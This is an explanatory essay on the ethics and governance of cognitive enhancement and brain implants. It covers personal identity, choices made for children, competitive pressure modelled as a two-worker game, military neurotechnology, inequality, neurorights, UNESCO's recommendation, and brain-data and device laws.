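Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, an essay in PLOS Biology, consider a less drastic worry, that implants would stop people being true to themselves. If everyone has a fixed core of natural traits, changing those traits threatens authenticity. If authenticity instead means living by values one has thought about and endorsed, an implant that served those values would not threaten it. Gordon and Seth also discuss the increasingly common view that there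 is no single stable self and that people keep changing without noticing. On that view, an implant might only speed up this change, though perhaps in directions that suit its manufacturer.

They find it fairly benign if someone gets an implant to stop having an addictive personality. It is much trickier if an implant she already had gave her the wish to change. She would sincerely endorse the new change, so checking it against her values would not reveal the problem. Her doctors would have to find out how she came to want it, perhaps by switching off the first implant and asking her again.

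The philosopher Susan Schneider makes a more drastic argument in Nautilus' *You Won't Survive a Merger with AI*, where she warns of two separate dangers. The first is that nobody knows whether microchips can support consciousness. If they can't, she explains in Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, replacing the conscious parts of a brain with chips would diminish or end the person's conscious life. The result might behave as before but feel nothing. The second is that even if chips can be conscious, the person left after too many changes "may not even be you", and nobody would necessarily notice when the original person ended.

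Schneider argues against "patternism", the view that a person is a pattern of information, like software, and survives as long as the pattern does. Its supporters, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, observe that the body constantly replaces its atoms without the person dying. But a pattern can be copied. If a scanner made a digital copy of the water manager and left her unharmed, she and the copy couldn't both be her, even though both would have her pattern.

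A patternist could require the pattern to follow one continuous path through space and time, which would exclude the copy. *Artificial You*, a review of Schneider's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, reports that she finds this more realistic but thinks it still provides no principled line between small, gradual enhancements, which a person presumably survives, and uploading, which a person wouldn't. If surgeons replaced one per cent of a brain every month, nothing of the original would remain after 100 months, yet the person would not seem to have died in any particular month.

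Existing implants are far from this. According to Gordon and Seth, state-of-the-art implants have about 1,000 electrodes, each of which detects a few neurons. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. At three neurons per electrode, an implant records from roughly one in five million, and it isn't designed to replace any of them.

The usual reply to Schneider comes from psychological continuity theory, which holds that a person persists through overlapping chains of memories, beliefs and preferences. A woman of 80 may remember nothing from when she was five, but she remembers being 50, and at 50 she remembered being 25. If every stage of an enhancement preserved enough of these links, she would still be the same person at the end, whatever her brain was made of. Parfit went further and argued that identity matters less than people think. In his view, the end of strict identity would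 not be a disaster if the links continued.

This is a good answer to the worry about gradual change but a weaker one to the worry about consciousness, because a machine might store the right memories and preferences without experiencing anything, and few people would consider that survival. Philosophers who identify a person with her living body would accept implants of almost any power but reject uploading.

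Continuity also doesn't settle who should judge the change, since the same person can hold opposite views at 20 and 60. How people see themselves may matter more in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports research in which people considered moral character and personality most central to who they are. So a drug that changed someone's compassion might seem to make her a different person, even if a drug that doubled her memory didn't.

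There is little evidence about how often implants have this effect. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) say critics have raised important questions about claims that stimulation changes personality, and describe their own position as "deflating, but not bursting, the bubble". Lyreskog and colleagues describe interviews with six people with epilepsy whose implants warned them of likely seizures. One said, "with this device I found myself", because it had given them the confidence to make decisions. The implants only gave warnings, so the interviews are weak evidence about devices that alter emotion directly, but they show that a change in someone's sense of self can be welcome.

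### Choosing for children

An adult who regrets an enhancement at least had her own standards before it. A young child doesn't yet have settled values, so parents who change her temperament also help shape the person who will later judge their decision. A child made unusually compliant, for example, would probably approve of it.

Parents already shape their children through schools, habits and company, and Fekete thinks enhancement would extend this power without creating a new kind of authority. He applies the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that a child has a right to an open future. Parents hold some of a child's choices in trust until she can make them herself, so they shouldn't close off important options she might want as an adult. Better general learning would usually pass this test, but fierce competitiveness might not, because it would spoil some kinds of life even though it suits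 others.

Waiting until the child can decide is the simplest way to respect the right, but it can close options. A deaf child who gets a cochlear implant, which provides a sense of sound, should ideally get it before she is about three. She may lose a close connection to the Deaf community if her parents choose the implant, but if they wait, she may never hear as well as she could have. She might grow up glad of their choice either way, so her later approval doesn't show that it was right.

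The evidence on enhancement gives parents more reason to wait. Fekete reports that studies of brain stimulation in children are somewhat reassuring about the safety of the methods tested, but that there is not enough long-term evidence to judge attempts to change personality or values. Even brain training that only records activity through the scalp has given some children headaches and dizziness. Lyreskog and colleagues add that companies can sell non-medical devices of this kind with minimal safety data and no evidence that they work.

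Fekete would allow children enhancement as well as treatment for illness, since schools also give them new abilities. If an enhancement became safe, reliable and available to all, he thinks parents might have a duty to provide it, much as they must provide an education. That duty would cover abilities a child could use for her own purposes, but it wouldn't allow parents to choose her personality or ambitions.

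Embryo selection, which some advocates prefer as a way to produce people smart enough to solve alignment, raises a different problem because it determines which child will exist rather than changing an existing one. A girl whose parents selected her for intelligence could hardly say that the selection harmed her, since she would otherwise never have been born. But her parents could still restrict her choices after she was born, for example by raising her to solve alignment when she wanted to play the cello.

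## Could people refuse? Competition, inequality and law

An adult who understands an enhancement and doesn't want it may take it anyway because her rivals have. Ball suggests governments should protect people who opt out, but this is harder than banning compulsion because the pressure can come from other people's free choices.

### Two workers and one job

Suppose two equally able workers apply for a job worth 4 to whoever gets it. A treatment that would impress the employer costs 1, counting its price, its side effects and any dislike of having it. If both workers make the same choice, each has an even chance of the job. If only one has the treatment, she gets the job. On average, a worker ends up with:

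| Her choice | If her rival abstains | If her rival enhances |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 2 | 0 |
| Enhance | 3 | 1 |

She is better off by 1 if she enhances, whatever her rival does. Her rival reasons the same way, so both enhance and end up with 1 each, although they would have had 2 each if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The trap exists whenever the treatment costs less than half of what the job is worth. Making the treatment safer or cheaper therefore reduces the harm but not the pressure to enhance. Both workers would enhance at a cost of 0.1, losing only 0.1 each, and also at a cost of 1.9, losing nearly everything they stood to gain.

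Now suppose one of them has a heart condition that raises her cost to 3. Her best choice is to refuse, but her rival enhances, so she loses her chance of the job even though nobody has forced her to do anything. Her expected payoff was 2 before the treatment existed, and now it is 0.

If a better version comes out every year, each worker has the same reason to pay again, because the money already spent is gone either way. After three rounds, they have spent 3 each on an even chance of a job worth 4, and would have done better not to apply.

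### When enhancement also makes people more productive

So far the treatment has affected only who gets the job. Suppose it also lets each worker earn 2 more, in this job or another one. If both enhance, they now end up with 3 each, compared with 2 each if both abstain. Enhancing is still the best choice for each worker, but now it leaves both better off, as it does whenever the extra earnings exceed the cost of 1. If the employer keeps all the extra output, the workers are back to 1 each.

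*What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want*, a 2021 paper, offers one reason to value cognitive gains from enhancement, which is that ageing societies have more people with declining memory and processing speed, while problems such as climate change seem to demand more ability. If enhancement helped with those problems, even people who never competed with enhanced workers would benefit.

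Existing drugs help much less than either version of the example assumes. If test scores decided who got the job, methylphenidate would raise a worker's chances by about six percentage points, which is worth 0.24. At a cost of 1, neither worker should take it. But many people who take stimulants overestimate how much the drugs help them, and a worker who wrongly believes that her rival has a large advantage feels the same pressure as if she were right.

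The calculation also changes if the rival is a machine. If an AI would take the job from two unenhanced workers, they both end up with nothing by agreeing not to enhance. Enhancing would be worth it if it made them good enough to keep the job, but otherwise they would lose the job anyway and each be 1 worse off than if they had abstained.

### Pressure at work

Employers can come to expect enhancement without ever ordering it. Erler (2020), in *Neuroenhancement, Coercion, and Neo-Luddism*, replies to people who want to stop such expectations from making enhancement the "new normal". He contrasts these expectations with compulsion and most direct coercion. The contrast is reasonable, since nobody threatens the workers in the example, and employers already expect people to be able to read. But reading is useful even when everyone can do it, and learning to read carries no medical risk. Neither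 would be true of an enhancement that only changed who won.

There is little direct evidence of how much pressure workers feel. The rise in the use of drugs such as methylphenidate could reflect competition, but it could also reflect curiosity or easier supply. Acarturk and Mucen (2022), in *Performance in the Workplace*, predict that employers will offer contracts that set working hours by an employee's measured mental workload. A worker on such a contract would have a reason to take something that changed the measurement. Acarturk and Mucen base their prediction on growing research interest. They counted 23 articles with titles about mental work in manufacturing or the workplace from 2001 to 2005, and 248 from 2016 to 2020. These counts don't show that any employer has adopted such a contract.

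Leong (2026), in *Neurable Launches $499 AI Headphones That Read Brain Waves*, reports on headphones that are already on sale to consumers and that an office could buy for its staff. They monitor the brain and don't enhance it, but an employer who could see when workers' attention drifted might start to expect them to stay focused.

Opinion surveys, such as the one on 19 traits that Douglas cites, don't reveal much about this pressure. Both workers in the example could truthfully tell a pollster that they wished nobody would enhance, yet both would still do it. Pollsters would learn more by asking people what they would do if half their colleagues had already had the treatment.

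### Pressure in the armed forces

Soldiers are less free to refuse enhancement than office workers, and their commanders have more reason to insist on it. Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, describe how sensors and AI systems give soldiers more information to handle and less time to decide. Some military writers have concluded that people are now the least efficient part of the system. Mantellassi and Madziwa add that most military neurotechnology is still at an early stage, in the laboratories of a few countries.

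The US military already uses one kind of enhancement. According to Small Wars Journal, the Air Force still approves dextroamphetamine to keep its personnel alert. It has also tested devices that pass a current into the brain, hoping to help pilots learn faster. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on memory implants, including at Wake Forest, where Hampson's team worked. The stated aim was to help service members with brain injuries.

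Monitoring is further along. In *AI-powered military neurotech*, Sternstein (2026) reports on a $1.2 million Air Force project with Neurable, which makes the headphones. Researchers will compare people's brainwaves with their performance under different conditions, such as with and without enough sleep. The device is then meant to alert service members when their brain activity changes, so they can learn to adjust it. Kamienski expects stimulation to follow.

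James Giordano of the US National Defense University, speaking for himself, told Sternstein that forced use could create "a very dystopian basis for behavioral control". He wants service members to be able to opt out without penalty. The neurologist Sean Pauzauskie worries that superiors might discriminate against people who agree to the training but can't produce the desired brain activity. Neurable says its feedback is only for information, and the Air Force laboratory says it fully informs volunteers and anonymises their data.

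Those assurances apply only to a study. If a squadron used the headset routinely, an airman who declined it might be passed over for the best flying assignments, even though no officer had ordered him to wear it.

Countries can also put pressure on one another. Mantellassi and Madziwa list a neurotechnology "arms race" as a risk, and the two-worker example applies here too. Military strength matters mostly relative to an opponent's, so if two rival armies enhance their soldiers equally, neither gains much security and both bear the costs. Higher productivity could still leave the two workers better off, but it does little to help the armies.

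### Whether the rich would pull further ahead

In Hankyoreh's *서울대 졸업장보다 뇌 속 ‘칩’ 등급 본다?* (2026), the Korean futurist Son Hyeon-ju imagines a job interview in Seoul in 2050. The applicant has top exam marks and a degree from the country's most prestigious university, but the interviewer asks only about his brain chip. The chip processes 450 bits per second, about 40 times the current record for a cursor implant, and has a high grade for filtering emotion. The interviewer wonders whether he has missed an update, because his empathy score is rather low.

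Son fears a society in which people buy ability instead of developing it. Wealthy parents would buy enhancements for their children, who would earn more and buy better ones for their own children. South Korea's competition for university places is already unfair, but Son thinks it at least lets poor families hope to succeed through hard work.

Such a gap could grow over generations. Suppose one family earns 100 and another earns 50, and only the richer one can afford an enhancement that raises income by 20 per cent each generation. After three generations, the richer family earns about 173 and the other still earns 50, so the ratio of their incomes has grown from 2 to about 3.5.

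Cheap access could prevent this. If both families gained 20 per cent, the ratio would stay at 2. It would shrink only if the poorer family gained more. If the poorer family gained 30 per cent each generation and the richer one 10 per cent, they would earn about 110 and 133 after three generations. Trials of stimulants and electrical stimulation suggest that people who start with low scores often gain most, although a low scorer isn't necessarily poor.

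Son's argument also requires an enhancement that is powerful and expensive, and none exists yet. Drugs that move an average person up by a few percentiles are unlikely to create a new aristocracy. Rich families can already buy private tuition, which may well help their children more than the drugs would.

Son wants public healthcare to provide enhancement so that everyone can have it. *A Critical Perspective on NeuroRights*, a 2021 paper, objects that a right to equal access would itself set new standards at school and at work, and that people who didn't want to enhance would feel pressure to meet them. In the two-worker example, making the treatment free helps a worker who wants it but can't pay, but it doesn't help the worker with the heart condition, and it makes her rivals more likely to enhance.

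### The right to enhance and the right to refuse

Cognitive liberty is the claimed right to alter one's own mind by technical means, and to refuse such changes. *On Neurorights*, a 2021 paper, traces the idea to the early 2000s and quotes an early definition of it as "the right and freedom to control one's own consciousness and electrochemical thought process". *Neurorights*, a 2026 comparison of legal reforms, also includes both using and refusing neurotechnology in the right.

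The freedom to enhance and the freedom to refuse can conflict, because a worker who enhances herself makes it harder for her rival to refuse. *Neurotechnological cognitive enhancement and human rights* (Istace and Van Assche, 2026) describes the relationship between enhancement and human rights in its subtitle as "a complex dynamic between empowerment and constraint".

Cognitive liberty is one of several proposed "neurorights". Two influential lists appeared in 2017. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity (the preservation of a person's identity). The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and his colleagues proposed protecting privacy, consent, agency and identity, guarding against bias, and ensuring fair access to enhancement. The 2023 paper *On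 pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation* points out that Ienca and Andorno's list has no right of access to enhancement. A government that adopted their list would therefore have no duty to provide access.

Some lawyers doubt that new rights are necessary. Christoph Bublitz argues in UOC's *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have* that courts and governments should work out what existing rights mean for the brain. *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*, a 2026 paper, however, argues that older protections are inadequate against technology that acts on the brain directly, because those protections dealt with propaganda and similar influences.

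Existing treaties offer some protection against forced enhancement. *Guiding Principles for States on Human Rights* (Ligthart and Istace, 2025) draws on UN interpretations of the right to freedom of thought, which forbid changing someone's thoughts without consent, including by altering how the brain works. But treaties are better suited to stopping the state or an employer from forcing an implant on someone than to helping a worker who loses a job to an enhanced rival.

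### What UNESCO recommends

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. According to a guide from three national commissions for UNESCO, it "prohibits" explicit and implicit coercion to use neurotechnology and "demands" that any use at work be strictly voluntary. Employers should consult workers first, get each person's active consent and let anyone stop at any time. Governments should make sure their rules on enhancement don't worsen inequality or lead to discrimination.

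Despite those verbs, the Recommendation isn't legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes. A worker whose employer ignored it could sue under it only if her country had made it law.

Ligthart and Istace say that states should not allow employers to monitor workers' brains in real time, whereas UNESCO would allow it with consent and safeguards. They also apply the consent requirement to state employees, including soldiers, but leave the use of neurotechnology in warfare to other branches of law. Outside work, they think people should be free to buy neurotechnology within limits, and that governments may monitor how enhancement affects equality. Their principles are also only advice, although the treaties behind them bind the countries that have ratified them.

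Experts reporting to the Council of Europe (2026) called in April for targeted recommendations and human rights impact assessments. GESDA's *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind* describes discussions at the UN Human Rights Council and predicts standards and dialogue rather than a single treaty.

### Laws on brain data

Chile changed its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the data from it. *Cognitive frontiers*, a 2025 paper, reports that the country's Supreme Court upheld these protections in August 2023. Chile's Senate also approved a more detailed bill on identity, free will and mental privacy, but the bill needs more than Senate approval to become law.

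Sternstein reported in January 2026 that California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana were the only US states that protected neural data, all through their consumer privacy laws. The main federal medical privacy law covers healthcare providers but not most companies that make wearable devices.

These laws could limit what a headphone company does with its customers' brainwaves. They barely affect enhancement itself, because a worker can take a pill or have her brain stimulated without anyone recording data.

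### How device rules treat enhancement

Regulators usually decide whether something is a medical device by its purpose, not by how dangerous it is. *Non-invasive brain stimulation and neuroenhancement*, a 2022 paper, gives the example of a chainsaw, which is dangerous but isn't a medical device because it doesn't treat a disease. For the same reason, a company can avoid American medical-device rules by selling a brain stimulator for wellness or sharper thinking and making no claim about a disease.

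The European Union closed this gap in May 2021 by treating all electrical and magnetic brain stimulators as medical devices, whatever their purpose. Maslen, Douglas and colleagues had proposed extending medical-device rules to enhancement in *The regulation of cognitive enhancement devices* (2014). The EU later reclassified the stimulators, and Antal, Ganho-Ávila and colleagues call the result "an existential threat to research and treatment" in *The consequences of the new European reclassification of non-invasive brain stimulation devices* (2024). The European Institute of Bioethics now asks the EU to separate therapy from enhancement in law, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*.

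Implants face stricter limits in practice because they require surgery, and Neuralink's LINK trial is open only to patients. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, a 2025 paper, proposes a halt to implants for healthy people until researchers understand how the devices affect the mind. If everyone obeyed the halt, it would also stop workers from competing to get implants.

| Rule | What it covers | Force |
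|---|---|---|
| Human rights treaties | Privacy, health, freedom of thought | Binds countries that have ratified them |
| UNESCO's Recommendation | Neurotechnology in general, including enhancement | Advises |
| Ligthart and Istace's principles | How existing treaties apply to neurotechnology | Advises |
| Neurorights | Control of one's own mind; in Yuste's list, access to enhancement | Proposal, unless a country adopts them |
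| Chile's constitution | Brain activity and the data from it | Binds in Chile |
| Four US states' privacy laws | Consumers' neural data | Binds in those states |
| EU device rules | Electrical and magnetic brain stimulators, for any purpose | Binds in the EU |
| US device rules | Devices sold to diagnose or treat disease | Binds in the US |

### Making it affordable to refuse

Device rules can make enhancement safer, but more workers will be tempted to use it if the risk is lower. A law against punishing people who refuse would help if an employer openly demanded an implant, but it would help less if the employer hired whoever performed best without asking how they did it.

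A government could instead penalise enhancement. In the two-worker example, any penalty above 1 would persuade both workers to abstain if it were certain to be imposed, and both would be better off. But if inspectors caught only one user in ten, the fine would have to exceed 10, which is more than twice what the job is worth. Inspectors might be able to detect a drug that stays in the blood, but would find it very hard to detect a brain stimulation session from the week before.

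Reducing what people lose by refusing would require no inspections. Suppose whoever failed to get the job received 2.5 from another job or public support. If both workers abstained, each could then expect 3.25, the average of 4 and 2.5. A worker who enhanced alone would get the job but keep only 3 after paying for the treatment, so she would have no reason to enhance. Somebody would have to fund the 2.5, but this income would also protect the workers if an AI got the job.
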